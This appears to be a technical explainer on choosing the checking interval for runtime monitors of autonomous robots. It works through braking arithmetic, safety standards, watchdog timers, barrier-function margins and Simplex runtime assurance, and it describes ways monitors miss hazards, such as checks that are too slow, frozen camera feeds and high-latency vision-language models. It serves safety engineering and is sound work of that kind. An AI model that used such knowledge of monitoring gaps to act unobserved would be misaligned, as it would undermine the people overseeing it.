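# How Often a Monitor Must Check an Autonomous Agent in the Physical World

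## What a check is and which times decide how often to make one

Runtime monitoring means observing a machine while it works and stopping or correcting it before it does harm. It matters most for autonomous machines, which select their own next action, such as warehouse robots, delivery vehicles, drones, and humanoids on a factory line. The monitor is whatever observes the machine and can intervene. It may be a sensor circuit on the brakes, a program that reads the machine's position, a person at a screen, or a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text). Most monitors work intermittently, making separate checks and leaving the machine unobserved between them. A check is one observation followed by a verdict, either to carry on or to intervene.

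This example uses a hypothetical warehouse robot with illustrative figures. The robot drives at 1.0 m/s and has an arm for lifting boxes onto shelves. It brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop from full speed. A proximity sensor at the front can switch on the brakes 0.1 s after it detects an obstacle. How long the robot can safely act unobserved depends on the hazard as well as the robot. One second is too long if somebody has just stepped in front of it, but needlessly short if the danger is a battery that takes minutes to overheat.

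Robots driven by AI already do some physical work well. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, humanoids whose arms and hands ran on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted loose metal brackets with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). General-purpose language models are less consistent. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, and that all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

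### From the first sign to the harm

Suppose a person steps into the example robot's path, 1.25 m ahead of it. If nothing intervenes, the robot hits the person 1.25 s later. Braking takes up 0.25 m, so the brakes must come on by the time the gap has shrunk to 0.25 m, which happens at 1.0 s. That moment is the point of no return: the last moment at which starting an intervention still prevents the harm. The time from the first sign that a monitor could detect to the point of no return is the hazard onset time, here 1.0 s. (Engineers in the process industries use a close relative of it, the process safety time.)

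The half second of braking is the robot's reaction time, the time from the start of an intervention until the machine is in a safe state. The point of no return already allows for it, so subtracting it again when setting an interval from the hazard onset time would count it twice. Subtracting 0.5 s from the moment of collision puts the point of no return at 0.75 s, a quarter of a second too early, because a braking robot covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed. The mistake is on the safe side here, but it would remove a quarter of the time available.

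The hazard onset time also depends on the monitor. The proximity sensor cannot detect the person until they are in front of the robot. A ceiling camera might detect the same person two seconds earlier, as they walk towards the aisle. The point of no return does not change, so the hazard onset time grows from one second to three.

The interval, T, is the time from the start of one check to the start of the next. The latency is the time from an observation to the start of an intervention. A hazard goes undetected longest when it starts just after an observation. If the person steps out 0.1 s after the sensor's last observation and the latency is 0.1 s, a sensor that checks every 0.5 s leads to an intervention 0.5 s after the person steps out, while one that checks every 2 s leads to an intervention after 2 s.

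| Time after the person appears | Check every 0.5 s | Check every 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Next observation | Robot at full speed |
| 0.5 s | Brakes come on, gap 0.75 m | Robot at full speed |
| 1.0 s | Robot stands still, 0.5 m short of the person | Point of no return passes |
| 1.25 s | No collision | Collision |
| 1.9 s | | Next observation |

The slower sensor is just as accurate as the faster one. It would have recognised the person perfectly well at 1.9 s.

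Interval and latency are easy to confuse, but a short interval does not make up for a long latency. A vision-language model that works on several images in parallel could start a check every 0.1 s and still need two seconds to reach each verdict. The monitor would then make ten checks a second but still apply the brakes too late for this person.

A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without causing the harm in question. For the driving robot, standing still is a safe state. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in robots, points out that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. The robot may instead need to make a controlled move to the least risky condition, for example by lowering its load before stopping. Such a move usually takes longer than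 braking, so the point of no return comes earlier.

### How fast the robot acts and how often it looks

A robot's controller issues movement commands, and the control rate is the number of commands it issues per second. With many current learned controllers, a robot that issues 25 commands a second takes in its surroundings fewer than 25 times a second.

These controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output movements. They typically output these movements in action chunks. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes an action chunk as a short sequence of movements that the model generates from one observation of the scene and a simpler low-level controller then carries out. The prediction horizon is the number of steps the model plans from one observation, and the execution horizon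 is the number the robot carries out before the model processes a new observation. The execution horizon can be much shorter than the prediction horizon.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, measured how these lengths affect performance when objects move, using their own settings for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. In two simulated sets of tasks, the best prediction horizon was one second of motion, which was 25 steps at 25 commands a second in one set and 30 steps at 30 commands a second in the other. With longer chunks, the robot kept carrying out a plan for an object that had since moved. In a test with a real arm picking cubes from a conveyor belt at 20 commands a second, the arm did best when it took a new observation after 5 steps (0.25 s) with one training snapshot of the model, and after 15 steps (0.75 s) with a later snapshot.

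A model often doesn't fix how long a robot moves on one look. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of models for two-armed robots from Microsoft Research, treats the control rate and the prediction horizon as choices made in training. It leaves the execution horizon to be chosen at deployment, so the robot may carry out the whole chunk or replan after part of it. Whoever installs the robot therefore partly decides how long it moves on one look, and anyone who designs a monitor for it needs that time in seconds, not just in steps. When Li and colleagues raised the command rate from 20 to 30 per second on their fastest belt, one method's success rate rose from 13% to 93%. They attribute the rise to the robot finishing the same chunk sooner, which gave the object less time to move away. They ran only 15 trials per setting, so the percentages are imprecise, but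 a jump of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

Computing time adds to the age of the information. In synchronous execution, the robot stops after each chunk while the model computes the next one; in asynchronous execution, it keeps moving. Asynchronous execution generally works better with moving objects. In Li and colleagues' conveyor trials, with a look every 10 steps, asynchronous versions succeeded in 60–75% of trials and synchronous ones in 20%. But in asynchronous execution the robot always acts on an image that was already old when the chunk began. If the model needs 0.1 s to compute and the robot then carries out 15 steps at 20 per second, the last step uses an image 0.85 s old. In that time, a cube on the trials' fast belt, which moved at 5 cm/s, travels about 4 cm, and the example robot, at 1.0 m/s, travels 85 cm.

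One reason to use a separate monitor is that making the controller look more often can make it worse. The later π0.5 snapshot barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so when it replanned too soon, it received almost the same image, predicted the same slow start and never got past it. Li and colleagues also tried letting the model end a chunk early when its predictions were uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed length. The model's uncertainty can be low even when an object is about to move away, so it was a poor signal of when to look again, and measuring it took extra computing time.

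The more basic reason is that the controller looks only to choose the next movement, not to check whether the robot should be moving at all. If a controller is set to put a box in the wrong place, looking more often will make it put the box there more accurately. The monitor's interval is therefore a separate choice, and it can be shorter or longer than the time between the controller's looks.

One robot may well need several checking intervals at once, such as one for collisions and another for overheating. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about control in *Physical AI*. They argue that the useful response time depends on the physical process, and that a robot can plan a task slowly while correcting its grip rapidly.

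### Four hazards for the example robot

The example robot faces four hazards, which differ mainly in how much time they leave.

| Hazard | First sign a monitor could detect | Time available | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the path | A person 1.25 m ahead | 1.0 s to the point of no return | No, if the person is injured |
| The arm swings a load across the aisle | The arm starts to move | Less than 0.8 s, the length of the whole swing | No, if it hits somebody |
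| A damaged battery heats up on a shelf | A slight rise in temperature | 10 minutes on average to the point of no return | No, once it burns |
| A stack leans a little more with each box | A lean of a few millimetres | The stack falls after 30 boxes | Partly: people can restack boxes but not mend broken goods |

The swing is the only one of the four that ends by itself. The arm is still before and after it, so an observation at either time shows nothing wrong. The swing may also fall entirely within one action chunk. At 25 commands a second, a 0.8 s swing takes 20 commands, which fit in a 25-step chunk. If the robot carries out the whole chunk, its own controller takes no new image during the swing either.

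In the battery case, the robot puts the battery on the shelf and drives off within seconds, and the battery keeps heating. Stopping the robot at that stage achieves nothing. To intervene, a person or machine has to move the battery to a place where it can burn harmlessly, and the reaction time is however long that takes.

The stack's hazard onset time is counted in boxes, so it depends on how fast the agent places them. At one box a minute, the stack falls after half an hour, and at one every ten seconds, it falls after five minutes. A monitor that compares each box only with the one beneath it could pass all thirty, because no single box looks badly placed.

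Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, offer a reason to expect this spread. They place robot hazards on a spectrum. At one end are plainly physical hazards, such as collisions, which a monitor can recognise from positions and speeds. At the other are hazards that depend on what things are and what they are for, such as a blanket left on a space heater. These take more understanding to recognise, but they also tend to leave more time between the mistake and the harm. The battery fits this pattern, because the monitor has to recognise that the battery on the shelf is damaged but has minutes to do so. The tendency is helpful, since the monitors with the most understanding are often slow, but it does not always hold. In another of their examples, a robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Recognising the danger takes knowledge of infants, and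 the time left may be only a few seconds.

### Three quantities and two aims

The right interval depends first on action speed, meaning how much the machine can change between two checks. Speed also affects the hazard onset time. At 0.5 m/s the example robot stops within about 6 cm, so it has nearly 2.4 s before the point of no return when a person appears 1.25 m ahead. That is more than double the time it has at twice the speed. Slowing the robot down is therefore an alternative to checking it more often, although the warehouse then moves fewer boxes per hour.

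The second quantity is the hazard onset time, which sets the scale for the interval between checks. The third is reversibility, which affects how useful a late check is. If the robot has been putting boxes on the wrong shelf, a check an hour later is still useful, because people can stop the robot and move the boxes back. If the robot has injured someone, a late check can at best prevent another injury.

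These quantities determine the interval only once somebody has decided what the interval is for. One aim is to guarantee that the monitor catches every hazard of a given kind before its point of no return. The longest safe interval is the largest T that achieves this, and it depends on the shortest hazard onset time rather than the average. If batteries take ten minutes on average to reach the point of no return but some take only two, a check every five minutes will miss some of the fast ones. If nobody can put a lower limit on the onset time, no interval gives a guarantee. The guarantee also covers only timing, so it assumes that the monitor recognises the hazard when it observes it and that somebody or something then acts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the second assumption can often fail with human operators, who may lack the information, time or authority to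 step in.

The other aim is the lowest expected cost. Each check has a cost, whether for computing, a pause in the robot's work, or the wages of a person who walks to the shelf. Each hazard that isn't caught in time has one too, and formulas from maintenance engineering give the interval that minimizes the total. If that interval is longer than the longest safe one, the operator who uses it accepts some harm because preventing all of it would cost more. The interval may also be shorter than the longest safe one. Checking the stack after every 25 boxes might catch each lean before the fall, but taking down 25 boxes is far more work than taking down five, so if checks are cheap, checking more often than safety requires lowers the total cost.

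Choosing the checking interval by lowest cost alone is reasonable when the risk is a damaged carton. When a person is in front of the robot, the interval has to satisfy the guarantee first, and the designer can then choose the lowest-cost interval that does.

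## Finding the longest safe interval

The longest safe interval for a hazard comes from one subtraction. A designer identifies the hazard, estimates the shortest credible time from its first detectable sign to the point of no return, and subtracts the longest time the monitor might need between an observation and the start of an intervention:

longest safe interval = shortest hazard onset time − worst-case latency

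In the worst case, the hazard begins just after an observation, and the intervention starts one checking interval T plus the latency after the first sign. For the person who steps out 1.25 m ahead of the example robot and stands there, the hazard onset time is 1.0 s and the latency is 0.1 s, so the sensor must check at least every 0.9 s. For the damaged battery, if the fastest credible case takes two minutes and somebody reaches the shelf 40 s after an alarm, a thermal camera must check at least every 80 s.

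The onset time is usually harder to find than the latency. Latency depends on equipment that the designer chose and can analyse, whereas the onset time depends on what people, batteries and boxes do. The designer must also decide which cases are not credible enough to include. For example, somebody could fall off a ladder directly in front of the robot, and no interval would help. The designer should record these exclusions, because the guarantee holds only for the remaining cases.

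### What the safety standards require

Engineers built this arithmetic into safety standards well before robots chose their own actions. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term process safety time. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to timing in these standards from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes it as the time between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the deadline for completing the protective action. Safety equipment tests itself at regular intervals, and the test interval plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. That rule concerns faults inside the equipment, such as a failed speed sensor, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting a person in an aisle.

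Process safety time ends later than the hazard onset time because it includes the reaction time. If the example robot brakes at the last possible moment, 1.0 s after the person appears, it stops at 1.5 s. The interval, the 0.1 s latency and the 0.5 s of braking must therefore total at most 1.5 s, so the interval can again be at most 0.9 s.

An older definition of process safety time gives a shorter interval. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000), a paper from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, ends the process safety time at the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. For the robot, that event is the collision at 1.25 s, which leaves only 0.65 s for the interval. This is safe but shorter than necessary. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* reports that the committee for IEC 61511, the related standard for the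 process industries, is dropping the term because people have used it so inconsistently, and is replacing it with "maximum equipment response time". Anyone who receives a process safety time from a supplier should ask exactly when it starts and ends.

The start of the hazard onset time can be as unclear as its end. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic shutdown systems, starts timing at the reading that triggers the shutdown, because the time of the original fault may be unknown. The hazard onset time starts at the first detectable sign for the same reason.

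Car makers use the fault tolerant time interval, which their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. In guidance for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments says checks must run often enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within that time. Engineers have to split the time between detecting the fault and reacting to it, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard offers very little guidance on how.

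A more serious weakness is that the calculated interval can look much more precise than it is. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but decide by subjective judgement when the hazardous event begins. Collisions mostly avoid this problem, because contact is unambiguous and its time can be calculated from geometry. But two competent engineers could easily disagree about which box makes the leaning stack dangerous.

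Analog Devices explains that the self-test interval matters less when a safety system has two channels, because the second can still stop the machine while the first is faulty. This exception does not apply to hazards outside the equipment. If two sensors observe an aisle at the same moments every two seconds, the aisle goes unobserved for as long as it would with one sensor.

### Why worst cases and not averages

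Suppose the proximity sensor checks every 1.6 s. A person who steps out at a random moment is equally likely to wait any time from zero to 1.6 s for the next observation. Latency adds 0.1 s, so if the wait exceeds 0.9 s, the brakes come on after the point of no return at 1.0 s. The robot would hit 44% of the people who step out and stand still, even though the brakes come on after 0.9 s on average.

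The same reasoning applies to each delay inside the monitor. A camera, a network, a program and a brake switch all take varying amounts of time. Analog Devices notes that the standards always add the maximum guaranteed times. Combining the delays statistically would give a smaller total, since they will rarely all be at their slowest together. One good reason to add the maximums is that the delays may not be independent, since a crowded aisle can slow both the program that looks for people and the network that carries its result. Another is that a robot that meets hundreds of people a day will eventually meet one at the worst moment.

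Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how long a robot takes to respond to a badly timed event. The robot's controller flashed a lamp, a vision program registered the flash and looked for people in the image, and the robot then slowed down. The response took longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The longest responses for four vision programs ranged from 305 to 812 ms, in which time somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers between 0.49 and 1.30 m. The measured times run until the robot has slowed down, so they already include the interval, the latency and the reaction time, and adding an interval to them would count it twice.

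Bricher and Müller ran each measurement for 300 s, which can reveal a typical bad case but not the slowest response in a year of operation. They call the result a relative estimate. IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety networks that Analog Devices quotes, allows measurements only as a "plausibility check" on a worst-case calculation. This rule is demanding for AI monitors because it is often hard to prove the longest time a large program on shared hardware could take.

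### A person walking towards the robot

People in warehouses mostly walk, and when someone walks towards the robot, both close the gap. For robot arms, engineers handle this case with speed and separation monitoring: a monitor tracks the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2025) incorporated most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications, which covers the separation distance in an annex that anyone claiming compliance must follow.

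The formula adds up six distances:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_p is the required separation, S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

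Machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a simplified version of the formula with constant speeds, and the example robot's figures fit it easily. In the worst case, the person walks for T + 0.1 + 0.5 seconds, the robot drives at full speed for T + 0.1 seconds, and braking takes another 0.25 m. Without the allowances for reach and measurement error, the distance needed in metres is:

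1.6(T + 0.1 + 0.5) + 1.0(T + 0.1) + 0.25 = 1.31 + 2.6T

If shelving hides people until they are 2.0 m away, T can be just under 0.27 s. The subtraction gives the same result. While the robot brakes to a stop, the person covers 0.8 m and the robot 0.25 m, so the point of no return is a gap of 1.05 m. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap shrinks from 2.0 m to 1.05 m in 0.365 s. Subtracting the latency of 0.1 s leaves 0.265 s.

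This person starts farther away than the one who stood still at 1.25 m, yet the sensor has to check more than three times as often. If the person started walking towards the robot from 1.25 m, no interval would be short enough, because the formula requires 1.31 m even when T is zero. The same is true for someone running towards the robot at 3 m/s from 2.0 m away, since the robot would need at least 2.15 m. ISO wrote its standard for workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. A designer would have to justify the walking speed again before using it in a shop or a home.

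The allowances can shorten the safe interval considerably. One of Bricher and Müller's programs, which draws a box around each person, had an estimated depth error of about 0.40 m. Adding that error to the distance needed would cut the example robot's longest safe interval from 0.27 s to 0.11 s. A program that identifies individual body parts had a depth error of about 0.15 m, which would leave 0.21 s if its latency were the same. However, it was the slowest of the four programs, so designers may have to choose between speed and precision.

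Worn brakes shorten the interval too. If the robot's deceleration drops from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the distance needed rises to 1.66 + 2.6T metres and the longest safe interval halves to 0.13 s. Process engineers often allow for wear by requiring the whole response to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary and calculates that it amounts to assuming the response slows by about 7% a year for ten years. That is plausible for a valve in a dirty pipe but excessive for electronics that hardly slow. For the robot, a designer would do better to calculate the interval using the weakest brakes that maintenance staff would still accept, then check that the brakes stay above that limit.

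Unlike the machines that ISO 10218 covers, the example robot drives around. ISO noted, in a proposal for a different standard, that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility. A separate standard for industrial mobile robots is meant to fill that gap, but it was still a working draft in mid-2026. The calculation therefore applies the method to a machine outside ISO 10218's scope. The physics is the same, although a driving robot can also tip over or skid.

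### Slowing down instead of checking more often

A slower robot closes the gap less quickly. It also takes less time to stop, so the person has less time to walk while it brakes, and its braking distance shrinks with the square of its speed. In the table, the brakes and the 0.1 s latency stay the same, and the person still comes into view at 2.0 m.

| Robot speed | Distance needed (m) | Time from first sight to the point of no return | Longest safe interval |
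|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.07 + 3.1T | 0.08 s | None |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.31 + 2.6T | 0.37 s | 0.27 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 + 2.1T | 0.73 s | 0.63 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 + 1.85T | 0.96 s | 0.86 s |

A sensor that checks every 0.5 s is too slow for the robot at 1.0 m/s but adequate at 0.5 m/s. The robot loses less working time if it slows down only near people. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes robots that slow down as somebody approaches, so that they can stop sooner if the person keeps coming. The longest safe interval then changes with the robot's speed, and the monitor must detect people early enough for the robot to slow down before they get close.

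In Bricher and Müller's trial, a robot arm tightening screws beside a worker took 35.1 s per cycle when it always moved at the slowest permitted speed. It took 27.0 s with a laser scanner that slowed it only when somebody was close, and 22.8 s with the best vision program. The trial covered one person and one task, so the exact time savings may not transfer. The robot also didn't have to stop to reach a safe state. It only had to slow to speeds at which contact would stay within the limits for force and pressure, such as 0.1 m/s for the chest and 0.05 m/s for the head.

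At 1.5 m/s, the brakes must come on within 0.08 s of first sight, but the sensor takes 0.1 s to switch them on. Even a monitor that observed continuously would respond too late. Whenever the latency exceeds the hazard onset time, the longest safe interval is negative and no schedule of checks works. For the example robot and a person at 2.0 m, this happens above about 1.45 m/s.

A slow monitor reaches this limit at any useful robot speed. Suppose a vision-language model with a latency of 3.1 s controls the brakes. At 1.0 m/s the robot needs 9.11 + 2.6T metres, so it must detect people more than 9 m away whatever T is. Slowing to 0.25 m/s reduces this distance only to almost 6 m, because the person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s while the model computes. In an aisle where people appear at 2.0 m, this model cannot be the collision monitor. The designer needs a faster monitor for that hazard or an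 earlier sign of it, for example from a ceiling camera with a view around the shelves.

### When a check fails to arrive

Scheduled checks offer no protection if the monitor crashes, and a crashed monitor can look just like one that has found nothing wrong. Engineers solve this with a watchdog timer, a separate countdown that the monitor has to reset after each check. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer puts the machine into its safe state, so a missed check is treated as a failed one.

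The longest safe interval, 0.265 s, also limits the timer's setting. Suppose the proximity sensor checks every 0.2 s, its program resets the timer after each verdict, and the timer applies the brakes after 0.25 s without a reset. If the program freezes just after a verdict, the brakes come on at most 0.35 s after the last observation. A person who came into view at 2.0 m just after that observation is still safe, because the point of no return comes at 0.365 s. The normal interval between checks has to be a little shorter than the timer's setting so that a slightly late check doesn't stop the robot.

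A watchdog also helps when nobody can prove a program's longest computing time. The designer sets a deadline, and the robot brakes whenever a verdict is late, so worst-case latency depends on a simple timer instead of a complicated model. The drawback is that the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily. At five checks a second, a program that misses its deadline once in a thousand checks stops the robot every 200 seconds on average, which is too often for a warehouse.

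An early reset can be as worrying as a late one, because the program may be skipping steps. Analog Devices therefore recommends that safety functions use a windowed watchdog, which accepts a reset only between an earliest and a latest time. The program should also reset the timer only after processing a new image. Otherwise a frozen camera could supply the same picture of an empty aisle indefinitely, and every check would still arrive on time. A watchdog can't detect incorrect verdicts, so the monitor needs separate tests for those.

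### Machines that cannot simply stop

Watchdogs and emergency stops usually cut the power or apply the brakes, but some machines need power and control to stay safe.

The example robot becomes such a machine when its arm holds a heavy box at shelf height. Hard braking could throw the box or tip the robot over, and a loss of power could let the arm sink. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on holding a position and on loss of power. If the loaded robot may brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2.36 m at a speed of 1.0 m/s even with continuous observation, so no interval protects a person who appears 2.0 m away. At 0.5 m/s, the longest safe interval is 0.41 s. The robot should therefore drive more slowly with a raised load or lower the load before it sets off.

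An aircraft has to land before it can switch off its motors, so its reaction time is the time it takes to land. A drone with 20 minutes of battery, flying in a straight line away from its only landing place in still air, must turn back within 10 minutes, while the battery is still half full. A monitor that warned only when the battery was nearly empty would be far too late, however often it checked.

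Legged robots and robots that balance on wheels are harder still, because they can fall within about a second of losing control. ISO describes them as machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Their safe state might be standing stably, crouching or sitting on the floor, and they have to reach it under their own control. Suppose a humanoid walks at 0.5 m/s and needs 1.5 s to slow evenly to a stable stand. If the latency is 0.1 s and a person is walking towards the robot, it needs almost 3 m of separation even if the monitor observes continuously. If it detects people from 4.0 m away, the longest safe interval is 0.48 s.

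This calculation assumes that the humanoid's legs, battery and balance controller all work while it comes to a stand, but a fault in one of them may be the reason it has to stop. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls among the main trends in physical safety research. A balancing robot's watchdog should hand control to a backup controller that can lower the robot safely, and should cut power only as a last resort.

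The standards for these machines are unfinished. ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's stage record. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, with further rounds of review and approval to come before publication. The standard covers workplaces closed to the public, so it will not apply to a humanoid in a home, and it excludes aircraft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that, according to a guide for manufacturers, none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots had been published. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation nevertheless applies from 20 January 2027.

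China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) reports in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require a humanoid to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. The update requirement concerns movement and balance, so it doesn't limit how long a person can go unnoticed. The speed recommendation helps set that limit, but a designer still has to measure how long the particular humanoid takes to come to a stable stand, with and without a load, before setting the interval.

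## Bounding what can happen between two checks

So far the example robot has only driven straight ahead at a known speed between checks. A robot that chooses its own actions may also turn, speed up or swing its arm. A designer who cannot predict which of these it will do needs a limit on the effect any of them could have before the next check.

Control engineers study this problem as sampled-data control. A computer observes the machine at separate instants, computes a command each time and holds it until the next instant, while the machine keeps moving. Nothing corrects the machine between checks, so it can be safe at every check and still do harm in between, as the example robot can when it swings its arm.

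### A margin that lasts until the next check

Engineers usually use a safety margin function, h, calculated from the machine's position and speed. It is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

The value of h should be positive only while the agent can still avoid harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. When the example robot drives towards a shelf at full speed, h should therefore be the gap minus the 0.25 m that the robot needs to brake.

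A controller keeps h from becoming negative by obeying the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly the machine may use it up, and once the margin reaches zero, the machine may not reduce it further.

This works if the controller applies the condition continuously. Suppose α is 2 per second and, for simplicity, the robot can change speed instantly, so h is just the gap to the shelf. The robot's speed limit is then 1.0 m/s at a gap of 0.5 m, 0.5 m/s at 0.25 m, and so on, so it never touches the shelf. But if it sets its speed to 1.0 m/s at a gap of 0.5 m and doesn't update it for 0.6 s, it hits the shelf after 0.5 s, even though that speed met the condition at the start.

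Engineers prevent this by making the barrier condition stricter at each check. They add a term to its right-hand side that covers whatever could change before the next check, and this term grows with the interval T. It is hard to make the term large enough to be safe without making it so large that the robot can hardly move.

One such term comes from Niu, Zhang and Clark (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*. They first limit how far the machine's state (its positions, speeds and so on) can move during one interval:

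greatest change in one interval ≤ (β/Θ)(e^(ΘT) − 1)

β is the fastest the state can change, and Θ describes how strongly that rate depends on the state itself. The extra margin is proportional to e^(ΘT) − 1. For short intervals this is roughly ΘT, so doubling the interval doubles the margin, but for longer ones it grows exponentially. If Θ is 2 per second, going from a check every 0.1 s to one every second multiplies the margin by 29.

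The formula often allows for far more movement than necessary. With β at 1.0 m/s and Θ at 2 per second, it allows for 3.2 m in one second, although something with a top speed of 1.0 m/s can move only 1.0 m. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) proves that a designer who knows the top speed can multiply it by T instead, which gives a margin that grows linearly with T. The 2.6T in the formula for a person walking towards the robot is a linear margin. An exponential margin is still appropriate when the designer knows only the speed at the last check and the speed can increase the further the system moves. For example, a balancing robot that has begun to tip falls faster the further it leans.

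Breeden and colleagues improve on the linear margin by also using the machine's current speed. At each check, the controller forecasts h at the next check on the assumption that it keeps changing at its present rate. The forecast must leave a reserve:

h + T × dh/dt ≥ ½ηT²

η is the greatest rate at which the machine's approach to the limit can accelerate. The reserve is the most by which acceleration could make the forecast too optimistic. If the example robot can speed up by at most 2 m/s², the reserve is 1 cm for a check every 0.1 s and 0.1 mm for one every 0.01 s. A linear margin based on its top speed would be 10 cm and 1 cm.

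In simulation, Breeden and colleagues steered a simple vehicle around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows how far from the limit each kind of margin would keep the vehicle, in the same units.

| Margin | Check every 0.1 time units | Check every 0.01 time units |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 |
| Linear | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Based on acceleration | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

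The exponential margin is useless here because it applies the worst value of Θ in the safe region to every point in it. With checks every 0.1 time units, the exponential and linear margins made the vehicle turn away from its target. When a second obstacle in the simulation left a corridor only 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through using the acceleration-based margin but stopped when using the others.

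The acceleration-based margin is valid only if nothing in the scene changes speed abruptly. That is a reasonable assumption for a heavy robot, whose motors have known limits, but less so for people, who can go from standing to walking within a step. A designer could use the acceleration-based margin for the robot's movement and keep the linear margin for the person's. The controller also has to find a command that meets the stricter condition, and sometimes none exists. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), which uses a similar margin, guarantees safety between checks only when such a command exists at the check.

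### Settling for safety at the checks

In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) set a weaker requirement, which they call practical safety. A system is practically safe if, for any tolerance the designer chooses, a short enough interval between checks keeps the machine within that tolerance of the safe region at every check. The machine may stray slightly outside the region, and the definition doesn't cover what it does between checks.

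They accept this because the stronger guarantee depends on quantities such as Θ that are hard to estimate. Overestimating them for safety makes the machine very cautious, and engineers usually recover performance by checking extremely often. That may be impractical, and very rapid commands can cause vibrations that the model leaves out. They also argue that at high checking rates, violations between checks can be too small to matter or even to detect.

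In their simulations, a controller balanced single and double pendulums for 10 seconds from many starting positions. The intervals ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for the single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for the double one. The greatest distance outside the safe region fell once the intervals were short enough. Like Breeden and colleagues, they assume the designer has equations for how the machine moves, although an approximate solution is enough.

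Whether practical safety is good enough depends on how far the machine can move between checks. At 1.0 m/s, the example robot moves 1 cm between checks made every 0.01 s, and a designer can easily add a centimetre to the required separation. If the checks are 0.5 s apart, it moves half a metre between them, and a guarantee that holds only at the checks gives little protection to somebody standing in the aisle.

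### Handing control to a simpler controller

If the ordinary controller has no safe command to issue, or nobody can verify how it chooses commands, something else must be able to take over. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor radioed three times, but both relied on the unconscious pilot to pull up. The aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system could fly the aircraft itself, and it then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

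The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller can keep the machine safe but does the job less well. A decision module checks the machine at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.

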